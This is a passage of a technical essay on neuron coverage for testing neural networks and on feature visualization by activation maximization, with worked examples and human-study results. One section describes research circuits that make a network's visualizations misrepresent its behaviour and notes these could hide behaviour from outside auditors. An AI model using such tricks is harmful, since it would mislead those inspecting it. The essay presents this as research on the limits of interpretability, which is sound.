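Six years later, Holmes co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that comparisons at a fixed size are misleading. Another co-author, Rahul Gopinath, had reached the opposite conclusion from Holmes in 2014. He found that across 250 Java projects, coverage was strongly correlated with the share of mutants detected, and taking suite size into account made no difference. The 2020 paper makes three main objections to fixing the size.

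First, when two quantities rise together, holding one fixed leaves little variation in the other. If every test covered exactly ten new lines, all suites of 100 tests would have the same coverage, so coverage could not correlate with anything among them.

Second, developers write tests for a new feature or a known bug, and automatic generators build on the tests they already have, so neither draws a fixed number of tests at random. The number of tests is also somewhat arbitrary, because a developer can put one check in a test or ten.

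The third objection is mathematical. When a study asks whether a suite detects one particular fault, the answer is yes or no, and the correlation between a yes-or-no answer and a normally distributed quantity can't reach 1. If a share p of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is:

r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its right. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In one real case, 23 of a program's 6,068 tests detect the fault. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23, so the correlation can't exceed 0.56 however good the coverage measure is.

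This ceiling doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of detected mutants, but the other two objections do. They also apply to studies of neural networks that compare random suites of equal size, such as the one by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. The suites in these studies may be too alike, which would partly explain the weak correlations. Studies still need to account for size, and Chen and colleagues suggest a regression that estimates the effects of size and coverage together.

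A comparison between fuzzers is more relevant to fuzzing. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs. The coverage a fuzzer achieved correlated very strongly with the number of bugs it found, but ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not strongly agree with ranking them by bugs. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true.

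| Fuzzer | Branches covered | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 4 |
| B | 5,000 | 11 |
| C | 9,800 | 21 |
| D | 10,000 | 19 |

The correlation is 0.99, but the fuzzer with the most coverage isn't the one that finds the most bugs. Correlation mostly reflects the large differences between poor fuzzers and good ones, while choosing between C and D depends on small differences, so Böhme and colleagues recommend measuring agreement between rankings instead. Part of the disagreement may also be chance, because bugs are rare and their counts are noisy.

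Code coverage is therefore good for finding the parts of a program that tests miss, as Inozemtseva and Holmes accept, and it distinguishes very poor testing from good testing. It is at best a rough guide to which of two decent test suites is better. Even if neurons were exactly like branches, we could not expect neuron coverage to do more.

### Premise 2: a neuron is a meaningful part

A programmer chooses a branch's condition for a reason, but no one chooses what a neuron responds to, and for years many researchers doubted that single neurons stood for anything a person could name. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The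 leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a picture of a cat covers it, and the coverage metric then shows nothing left to test for that neuron, even though no test has contained a car.

Two publications from late 2026 challenge this view. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, including an example that Cammarata had helped to publish. The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Because neurons in such models can also output strongly negative numbers, the audit counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs,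 and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

Many apparent mixtures turn out to have parts connected by a shared history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But what counts as one job is partly a matter of judgement, and the share also depends on how weak an activation the researcher includes. Cammarata presents the 90% as a rough indication.

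The other publication, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic's alignment blog, November 2026), examines what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about John, the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single meaning on the output side, but a model could easily be right about one John and wrong about the other. Once a question about password cracking has covered the neuron, a question about the Gospel adds nothing to its coverage.

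Ordinary neuron coverage might not register this neuron, because the neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative and the standard formula counts only activations above a threshold. A tester would need separate coverage entries for positive and negative activations.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one mode of operation or one that far outweighs the rest. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The rare mode hardly matters for most purposes, but a fuzzer is meant to find rare behaviour. Neuron coverage counts this neuron as covered once a test has mentioned Colorado, so it gives the fuzzer no credit for later triggering the tornado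 mode.

The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the related concern that how interpretable a model looks depends on the data researchers use to examine it. An audit on ordinary text reveals less about the strange inputs a fuzzer produces.

Premise 2 is nevertheless better supported than it was in 2023, at least for recent models. But a neuron can have a clear meaning and still be too coarse a unit for testing. Cammarata found that one neuron in a smaller image network responds to many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for specific kinds. In the smaller network, a picture of a taxi covers the car neuron, so the coverage measure doesn't show that fire engines and hearses are untested.

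### Counting learned features instead

If neurons are the wrong unit, a tester can count something else. Kim and colleagues describe a criterion, Input Domain Coverage, that uses a variational autoencoder to turn each input into a short list of numbers. Each number stands for a feature the autoencoder learned from the data, such as the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit. The criterion measures how many combinations of feature values the tests include.

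Suppose there are ten features and the tester divides each into five ranges. The 45 pairs of features each have 25 combinations of ranges, which makes 1,125 items to cover. An uncovered item might be "very slanted and very thick". This is easier to act on than "neuron 4,071 is inactive", because the autoencoder can turn feature values back into a picture.

According to Kim and colleagues, Input Domain Coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. But it is computed without the network under test, so a test suite gets the same score for two networks with completely different weaknesses. The score describes how varied the inputs are and can't show which parts of either network they exercise. The same is true of geometric diversity, which also predicted faults better than neuron coverage.

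Another option is to extract features from the network with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The neuron coverage formula would work on these features unchanged, and if each feature stood for one concept, the cat-and-car problem would disappear. But the tester would have to train the autoencoder first, and anything the autoencoder failed to learn would be missing from the coverage map.

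The benefit may also be smaller than it once seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. But sparseness is only one reason to use these features, since a description that needs few neurons can still include neurons with several meanings. Better features also wouldn't solve the problem of the two Johns, because one feature can be involved in many facts.

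### Premise 3: passing a threshold is like running a line

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that networks have no explicit branches. They respond that a neuron influences later neurons less as its output falls, and not at all when the output is zero.

For a ReLU and a threshold of 0, this is correct. With a higher threshold the comparison breaks down, as two invented neurons show.

| | Activation | Weight to the next neuron | Contribution | Covered at 0.75? |
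|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.74 | 2 | 1.48 | No |
| Neuron B | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Yes |

Neuron A has about 16 times as much influence as neuron B, but neuron coverage treats A as if it had not run. Raising A's activation to 0.76 would change its contribution by less than 3% but would make it count as covered. A line of code has no such in-between state. The analogy to code coverage holds best at a threshold of 0, but at that threshold 25 images can be enough to saturate the measure.

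Even a neuron that outputs exactly zero has run its calculation, unlike a line of code that was skipped. Suppose a driving network has a neuron for pedestrians, and training has left its weights too small to respond to people in dark clothes. Given a picture of such a person, the inactive neuron causes an accident, because its faulty calculation outputs zero and the car drives on.

A program can fail in the same way if a wrong condition causes it to skip the line that applies the brakes. But the condition and the braking line are separate in the program, so a coverage tool reports that the condition ran and the line didn't. Neuron coverage has a single entry for both, so it marks the neuron as unexercised on the picture that exposes its fault.

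Recent measurements offer some support for thresholds. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every pass through the model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A high enough threshold, set separately for each neuron and each pole, might therefore roughly separate the activations that matter from those that don't.

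However, deleting a line that didn't run changes nothing, whereas the 2.9% rise in loss is an average. It could be a tiny increase everywhere or a large one on a few unusual words, and a tester would care much more about the second. The result also varies between models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

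The model that Tigges and colleagues tested does have parts that resemble branches. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. The computer doesn't run the other experts, so for that token they are like unexecuted code. Counting the experts that run would satisfy premise 3 almost literally, but it would probably be a poor guide for a fuzzer. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens over all the experts, so a modest amount of varied text should cover nearly every one.

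Thresholds also have a practical defence that doesn't depend on the comparison with execution. Kim and colleagues agree that a threshold divides a neuron's outputs artificially, but point out that it guarantees a score that never falls when a tester adds tests. AFL's buckets for hit counts are artificial too. A score that never falls is a good reason to use thresholds for recording coverage, but no reason to think that faults lie on the uncovered side.

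### Premise 4: a faulty part fails once a test exercises it

This premise is only partly true of programs. A line that divides a total by a count fails only when the count is zero. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how thoroughly test suites tested the code they ran. In HSQLDB, the suites with higher coverage detected a smaller share of the mutants in that code, hence the −0.35 in the table above. Still, many mistakes, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign, cause a wrong result almost every time the line runs.

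Pei and colleagues' example of a red-nosed clown shows how much weaker the premise is for neural networks than for code. A small network mistakes the clown for a car. Pei and colleagues compare the clown to the input 0xdeadbeef because random pictures will almost never activate the neurons "Nose" and "Red" together. The paper uses the example to show the danger of testing with low coverage, but tests can reach full neuron coverage without including the clown.

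Some invented numbers make it possible to follow the failure. Suppose the network computes its two scores like this and gives the answer with the higher one:

face = Nose + Eye

car = 2 × Red + 2 × Wheel

| Picture | Nose | Eye | Red | Wheel | Face score | Car score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | Face |
| Red car | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | Car |
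| Face with a red scarf | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Face |
| Clown | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Car |

At a threshold of 0.75, the ordinary face covers "Nose" and "Eye", and the red car covers "Red" and "Wheel". These two pictures give 100% coverage, and the network classifies both correctly. The fault is the weight of 2 that connects "Red" to the car score. Lowering it to 1 would correct the answer for the clown without changing the others. The red car fully exercised this weight but didn't reveal the fault, because the weight pushed the network towards the right answer.

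Pairwise criteria seem to be the obvious remedy. Neither of the first two pictures activates "Nose" and "Red" together, so counting pairs would reveal the gap, and a picture of a clown would fill it. This is an improvement because the tester now knows to look for red things on or near faces.

But the face with a red scarf fills the same coverage gap, and the network gets it right. A fuzzer that found the scarf first would not count the clown as new coverage. Counting groups of three or four neurons doesn't help, and neither does any other criterion based only on which neurons are on, because the two pictures activate the same neurons. They differ only in how strongly "Red" responds, 0.8 against 0.9. To separate them, a criterion would have to combine pairs of neurons with finely divided activation ranges, which makes 495,000 items to cover in a layer of 100 neurons with ten ranges each.

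Sign-sign coverage, the criterion modelled on MC/DC, has a similar weakness, because an ordinary face paired with the scarf would usually satisfy it as well as an ordinary face paired with the clown. Odena and Goodfellow add that the criterion needs special changes to work with convolutional networks and does not obviously extend to the attention steps of transformers.

Pairwise criteria therefore make the premise true only for failures that occur whenever two features appear together. The clown isn't such a case, because the network goes wrong when one sum exceeds another, and every feature in the picture adds to one of the sums.

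### Premise 5: new coverage is a step towards deeper failures

In the program that checks for 0xdeadbeef one byte at a time, an input must pass the first check to reach the second, so an input that covers a new line is closer to the crash.

Networks lack this required order. The computer runs every layer on every input, whether or not any neuron passes its threshold. Later neurons do depend on earlier ones in a looser sense, as when a neuron that detects wheels relies on earlier neurons that detect edges and curves. But almost any photograph contains edges and curves, so these early steps seldom hinder a search.

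Unlike the program, a network also provides a direct measure of how close an input is to failure. Suppose a network gives a picture of a stop sign a 95% probability of being a stop sign, and a fuzzer tries two mutations. The first activates a new neuron but leaves the probability at 95%, while the second activates no new neurons but lowers the probability to 70%. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves the first picture and discards the second, although the second is closer to a wrong answer.

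Gradients speed up the search, but a tester can use this signal without them by keeping any change that lowers the probability. A program that either crashes or doesn't gives the tester no such gradual signal.

Pei and colleagues added coverage because a search for wrong answers alone may keep finding the same fault. In this role, coverage spreads the search out and no longer marks steps towards any particular failure.

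Odena and Goodfellow defend the premise more directly. One property they wanted from their coverage measure was steady progress, so that "continued fuzzing yields continued gains". They also cite their search for NaNs, the results of undefined calculations, as a case where gradients might not help.

A common way for a classifier to produce a NaN shows why coverage might help. The network turns its raw scores into probabilities, and a class whose score is x below the highest gets a probability of roughly e^(−x). With 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds this to exactly 0 once x passes about 104. An unsafe formula for the network's error then multiplies 0 by log(0), which evaluates to minus infinity, and produces a NaN.

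If the network's answer is right, the error stays close to zero as the gap between the scores grows from 20 to 50 to 100, so the error's gradient is nearly flat and doesn't show that a failure is near. But the scores change a lot. If TensorFuzz tracks the layer that produces them, it could save the input with a gap of 50, mutate it, save one with a gap of 60, and continue up to 104. Each saved input would be a step towards the failure, as each correct byte is in the program.

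This plausibly explains why TensorFuzz found NaNs and random search didn't. The premise also has some force for text, because there is no character a hundredth of the way from "a" to "b", so a search can't follow a gradient directly.

These examples support guidance by new activations in general more than they support neuron coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, raising a score from 50 to 100 does not increase neuron coverage, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would not save inputs for that increase, even though such inputs lead to the NaN.

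## Activation maximization as a way to describe a unit

Activation maximization can show what kind of input would activate a neuron that no test has covered. It searches for the input that maximizes a chosen unit's activation, and researchers treat the result as a description of what the unit responds to. The unit can be a neuron, a whole channel, a class score, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. When the result is an image, researchers usually call it a feature visualization.

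Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method in this form:

x* = arg max h(x), over all inputs x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation, "arg max" means the input that makes it largest, and ‖x‖ is the input's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The length is fixed at ρ because otherwise the search could keep raising the activation by scaling up the input.

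Among inputs of length 1, a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1 has its highest activation, 3.7, at (0.55, −0.83), which is proportional to the weights. For a neuron in the first layer, activation maximization therefore only returns the weights, which researchers could already draw as a picture. It becomes useful in later layers, where the weights apply to the outputs of other neurons instead of pixels.

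Most later versions subtract a penalty instead of fixing the length:

x* = arg max [h(x) − λ · R(x)]

R(x) is large when the input looks unnatural, and λ sets how much that counts.

### The search, step by step

Erhan and colleagues' search works as follows:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
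3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Erhan and colleagues maximized the neuron's weighted sum before its activation function, so a flat stretch of that function could not stop the search. They tried the method on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, using nine random starting images per unit. To their surprise, most starting images led to roughly the same pattern, and each pattern mostly activated only the unit it was made for. On 20-by-20-pixel patches, different starting images led to different patterns. They suspected that the method had worked on the earlier data only because those data were so simple.

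### Why the raw result looks like noise

On a large image classifier, the basic search produces an image that resembles television static. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe these results as full of high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. The network responds strongly to these patterns, but they don't occur in photographs.

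One reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, and changing any one of them changes the activation by 0.01 times as much. If the search moves every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the activation, the activation rises by about 15. Nothing requires neighbouring pixels to move in the same direction, so the combined change looks like noise. Adversarial examples work in much the same way.

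The network's design also adds a regular pattern. Many convolutional layers move a small set of weights across the picture two pixels at a time. If the set is three pixels wide, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 count twice and their neighbours once. This makes the gradient stronger at every second pixel, which creates a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues think this is an important part of the explanation, though they don't claim to understand the noise fully.

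### Four ways to get a readable picture

**Smoothness penalties** make R(x) large when neighbouring pixels differ. R(x) can be the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, which gives the row of pixels 0, 1, 0, 1 a penalty of 3 and the row 0, 0, 1, 1 a penalty of 1. Blurring the image a little after each step has a similar effect. But the edge of an object is also a sharp difference between neighbours, so these methods suppress real edges along with the noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) got clearer pictures by combining several penalties of this general kind.

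**Random shifts** move, turn or resize the image slightly before each step. If stripes one pixel wide move by one pixel, every white stripe lands where a black one was, so a pattern that raised the activation may now lower it. A picture of an eye still looks like an eye after the same shift. The search therefore keeps only patterns that work in many positions.

**A Fourier parameterization** has the search adjust the strengths of waves instead of pixels. Any picture is a sum of such waves, from broad ones that make half the picture lighter and the other half darker to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in ordinary photographs, so Olah and colleagues scale the waves to make a step of a given size change a broad wave more than a fine one. They treat colours in a similar way.

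This makes the search take a different route, so it may stop at a different peak, but it is not a penalty because the same pictures still have the highest activations. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search. Their standard recipe runs for 2,560 steps and combines the waves with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, size changes of up to 5%, rotations of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels.

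**A generative model** restricts the search most. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. If G(z) is the picture that the generator makes from the code z, the search becomes:

z* = arg max h(G(z))

The gradient passes through both networks and changes the code instead of changing the pixels directly. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, this greatly improved the quality of the pictures.

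Restricting the search to images a generator can draw makes the results harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to fur and the generator can draw fur only as part of a whole dog, the search will produce a dog, and nobody can tell from the picture that the ears and legs came from the generator. Every remedy is a compromise between this and an unrestricted search, which shows only what the network responds to but produces images people can't read.

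A compromise that works for one network may fail on another. *SpiderNets* (2025) used feature visualization on networks that predict how much fear a picture causes. The settings that produced usable visualizations for a ResNet produced iridescent, hard-to-read patterns for ConvNeXtV2, a newer design. Fixing this would have required a stronger generative model.

### One peak, and the inputs below it

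The search returns an input near a peak of the unit's activation. It doesn't show how the unit responds to other inputs, as three invented units illustrate.

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9.5 |

A perfect search would produce a dog for all three. The description "responds to dogs" fits unit 2, but it omits unit 3's response to cars and unit 1's moderate activity for other animals, which may affect later layers far more often than its peak response to dogs does. The picture is evidence that this input activates the unit strongly, but not that the unit responds only, or even mainly, to such inputs.

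Another way to describe a unit is to find the pictures in a dataset that activate it most. One can also include pictures that activate it moderately. But features in photographs tend to occur together, so if a unit's strongest examples are all dogs' faces, it may respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. Olah and colleagues argue that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, because the optimized image doesn't need a face if eyes are enough to activate the unit.

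Several quite different kinds of input can also activate the same unit strongly. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives the example of a unit for the class "grocery store", which must respond to both rows of vegetables and a shop front seen from the street. An ordinary search may blend the two inappropriately. The paper's method makes a separate picture for each type of image that activates the unit.

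Olah and colleagues use a simpler remedy, often called diverse optimization. They make several pictures at once and add a term that rewards them for differing:

objective = (sum of the activations) − λ · (sum of the similarities between all pairs of pictures)

To compare two pictures, the method builds a table of numbers for each one, recording which channels of a layer are active at the same places. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because each table sums over all positions, moving an object to another corner hardly changes the score, so the search has to vary the content instead.

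For one unit in the image network Inception v1, the ordinary search produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Diverse optimization also produced pictures without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. The dataset examples supported this and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. For another unit, diverse optimization produced cats, foxes and cars.

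Optimizing the pictures to differ can introduce details, such as stray eyes, that have nothing to do with the unit. Every picture must also still activate the unit strongly, so diverse optimization could reveal the cars for unit 3 in the table but would probably miss the cats for unit 1.

### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a picture describes a unit well, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which new images will activate the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Inception v1 and the visualization method of Olah and colleagues. Participants looked at reference images for a channel and then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

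The reference images were either synthetic or natural (photographs from the dataset that produced extreme activations). In the first experiment, ten people saw both the images that activated the channel most and those that activated it least. A second experiment, with 23 people, also tested showing participants less.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
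| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image only | 64% | 73% |

The synthetic images clearly helped, since people without reference images scored close to 50%. But the photographs helped more, and people also gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average with them. Experts did no better than lay people. Channels the researchers chose for their readable visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones, so a biased choice of examples doesn't explain the gap.

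One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how a network handles natural inputs. That answer is fair for most users, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be the better guide to strange inputs. The test also used only photographs from the two ends of the activation scale, so it doesn't measure how well people can predict moderate activations.

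Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, then tested whether synthetic images have their supposed strength of isolating what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a square in the average colour of the pixels it hid. In one copy, the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a dog's eyes, for instance, someone who knows this should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

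The study recruited 323 people online and assigned 50 to each of the main experiment's five conditions. Participants given nine synthetic images as references were right 67% of the time. Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with natural images, a mixture of natural and synthetic images, or natural images blurred except for the most important patch. With no references, accuracy was still 60%.

Two simple rules that ignore the unit scored 63%. One picks the copy in which the main object is least hidden, and the other picks the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast. The synthetic images therefore added about four percentage points to what these rules achieve. But the task may have been too hard to separate good references from mediocre ones. The square had a fixed size, so it often couldn't cover exactly the part that mattered, and people did better when the effects of the two squares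 differed more. Even the two researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants.

Photographs had no advantage in this second test, so they aren't better for every purpose, but neither experiment found a task on which synthetic images did better than photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended this kind of test to nine networks and found that units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more data, were no easier to predict. The newest networks seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

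Newer visualization methods may do better. *VITAL* (2025) increases one activation and also aligns the distribution of activations with that of real images. In a study, 58 people judged how well its pictures matched a word or a set of photographs, and described pictures in their own words without any hint. VITAL's pictures did best, with a median similarity score more than 0.2 higher than those of competing methods.

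### Networks with misleading visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. They started with two existing units in Inception v1, one for feathers and one for donuts. They then trained a detector that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is easy, because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs along the way. Three more units combine these signals:

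B = max(0, donut − k · detector)

C = max(0, feather − k · (1 − detector))

A = B + C

The constant k is large enough to always make one of the two sums negative. The table shows how some invented activations pass through the circuit when k = 100.

| Input | Donut | Feather | Detector | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
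| Synthetic image during the search | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

On photographs, unit A behaves like the feather unit. During activation maximization, only the donut unit affects it, so the search produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits for every class in the network's last layer and swapped all the visualizations. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the detector was right 99.5% of the time.

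A second trick needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the original unit's activation exceeds the range for natural images. With these units added, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an outside auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues accept that this may rarely be plausible. They built the circuits mainly to prove that visualizations can fail to reflect behaviour on photographs. To check whether this also happens in a network nobody has tampered with, they compared the activations that different images of a class produce in each layer of the ordinary Inception v1. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same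 class score 1 on average and two of different classes score 0.

Geirhos and colleagues compared synthetic images of a class with photographs of that class at each layer of the network. In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity score was close to 0. In those layers, a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a pizza as to one of a cat. The score rose only in the last third. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

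Some of this difference is expected, because a picture that isolates the cause of an activation will leave out whatever usually accompanies it, such as the sky behind an aeroplane. That would explain a lower score, but it less easily explains a score near zero in layers that respond to parts of objects.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could infer from a perfect visualization. Suppose a search finds the inputs with the highest and lowest activation and reports both values. Someone who guesses the midpoint of those values as the unit's activation on any input will never be wrong by more than half the range. They proved that, without further knowledge of the unit, no method of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error. This remains true if the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or if its activation never falls when an input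 value rises.

Two functions can have the same minimum and maximum, at the same inputs, and still differ greatly in between. For x between 0 and 1, both x¹⁰⁰ and x^(1/100) have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, x¹⁰⁰ is almost exactly 0 and x^(1/100) is about 0.99.

Even linear functions can share a maximum and a minimum and still differ elsewhere, if they have more than one input. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, then 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. This case depends on how the search limits its inputs. With the fixed length that Erhan and colleagues used, the best input for a linear unit is proportional to its weights, so the two functions would have different visualizations. Units deep inside a network aren't linear,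 however, so this result doesn't apply to them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualizations are accurate for every conceivable unit, but they could still be informative about most real ones, as the 82% in the first human experiment suggests. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) tests the method on a model that predicts brain responses, and reports that the results match what neuroscientists already knew about which stimuli activate different areas of the cortex most strongly. Areas with well-known responses may be unusually easy cases, though.

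The critics and the method's developers disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests. Geirhos and colleagues call visualizations useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and recommend always combining them with dataset examples. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they used dataset examples to check their own conclusions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people understand newer vision networks, gives participants three hints, only one of which is a synthetic picture.

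### Searching over words instead of pixels

A search for the input that most activates a unit can't change tokens gradually, as it can change the brightness of pixels. It could instead adjust the list of numbers that a language model turns each token into. The result usually lies between real tokens, and replacing it with the nearest real one can remove most of the activation.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore search among real tokens. They maximize:

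f(t) − λ · (average of −log p over the tokens)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation on the prompt t, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The average, called cross-entropy, is therefore low for fluent text and high for gibberish. It serves the same purpose as smoothness penalties for images.

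Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the most informative text, so the method uses eight values at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate how much every possible replacement token would help at each position, and keep the 512 most promising ones per position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and replace one token in each copy with one of these candidates.
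4. Run the model on all 256 copies, and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, throw away all the prompts but one, so that the search can escape from a dead end.

Step 4 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The gradient only narrows the choice from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. One search takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor.

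Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in the model Pythia-12B in detail. The prompts that activated it most strongly contained "for example", "i.e." or the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie for example" that activated the neuron even more. They compared these prompts with the neuron's top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At a typical level of fluency, the prompts from the search produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the ordinary text did.

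Describing the same neuron only by its peak activations leaves out many of the prompts that activate it. Nearly every prompt that produced an activation above 5 had to do with examples, but many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to 5. A second neuron had no clear theme even at its highest activations.

Results also vary a lot between runs. Over 60 searches for the "example" neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single search can fall far short of the peak. This is partly because the method changes one token at a time. If a helpful word consists of two tokens, either token alone may make the text worse, so the search never reaches the whole word. A fuzzer has the same problem when a program checks a 32-bit number all at once.

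Thompson and colleagues searched for text that would push the model's internal state in a random direction. Their method did better than ordinary text only if they allowed gibberish. Among reasonably fluent prompts, the best examples from 100 million tokens of ordinary text did slightly better. The search is therefore most useful for finding unusual prompts that a dataset is unlikely to contain. It also takes less compute when only a few units are of interest, whereas one pass through a dataset can find examples for thousands of units at once.

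### Searching for inputs that activate learned features

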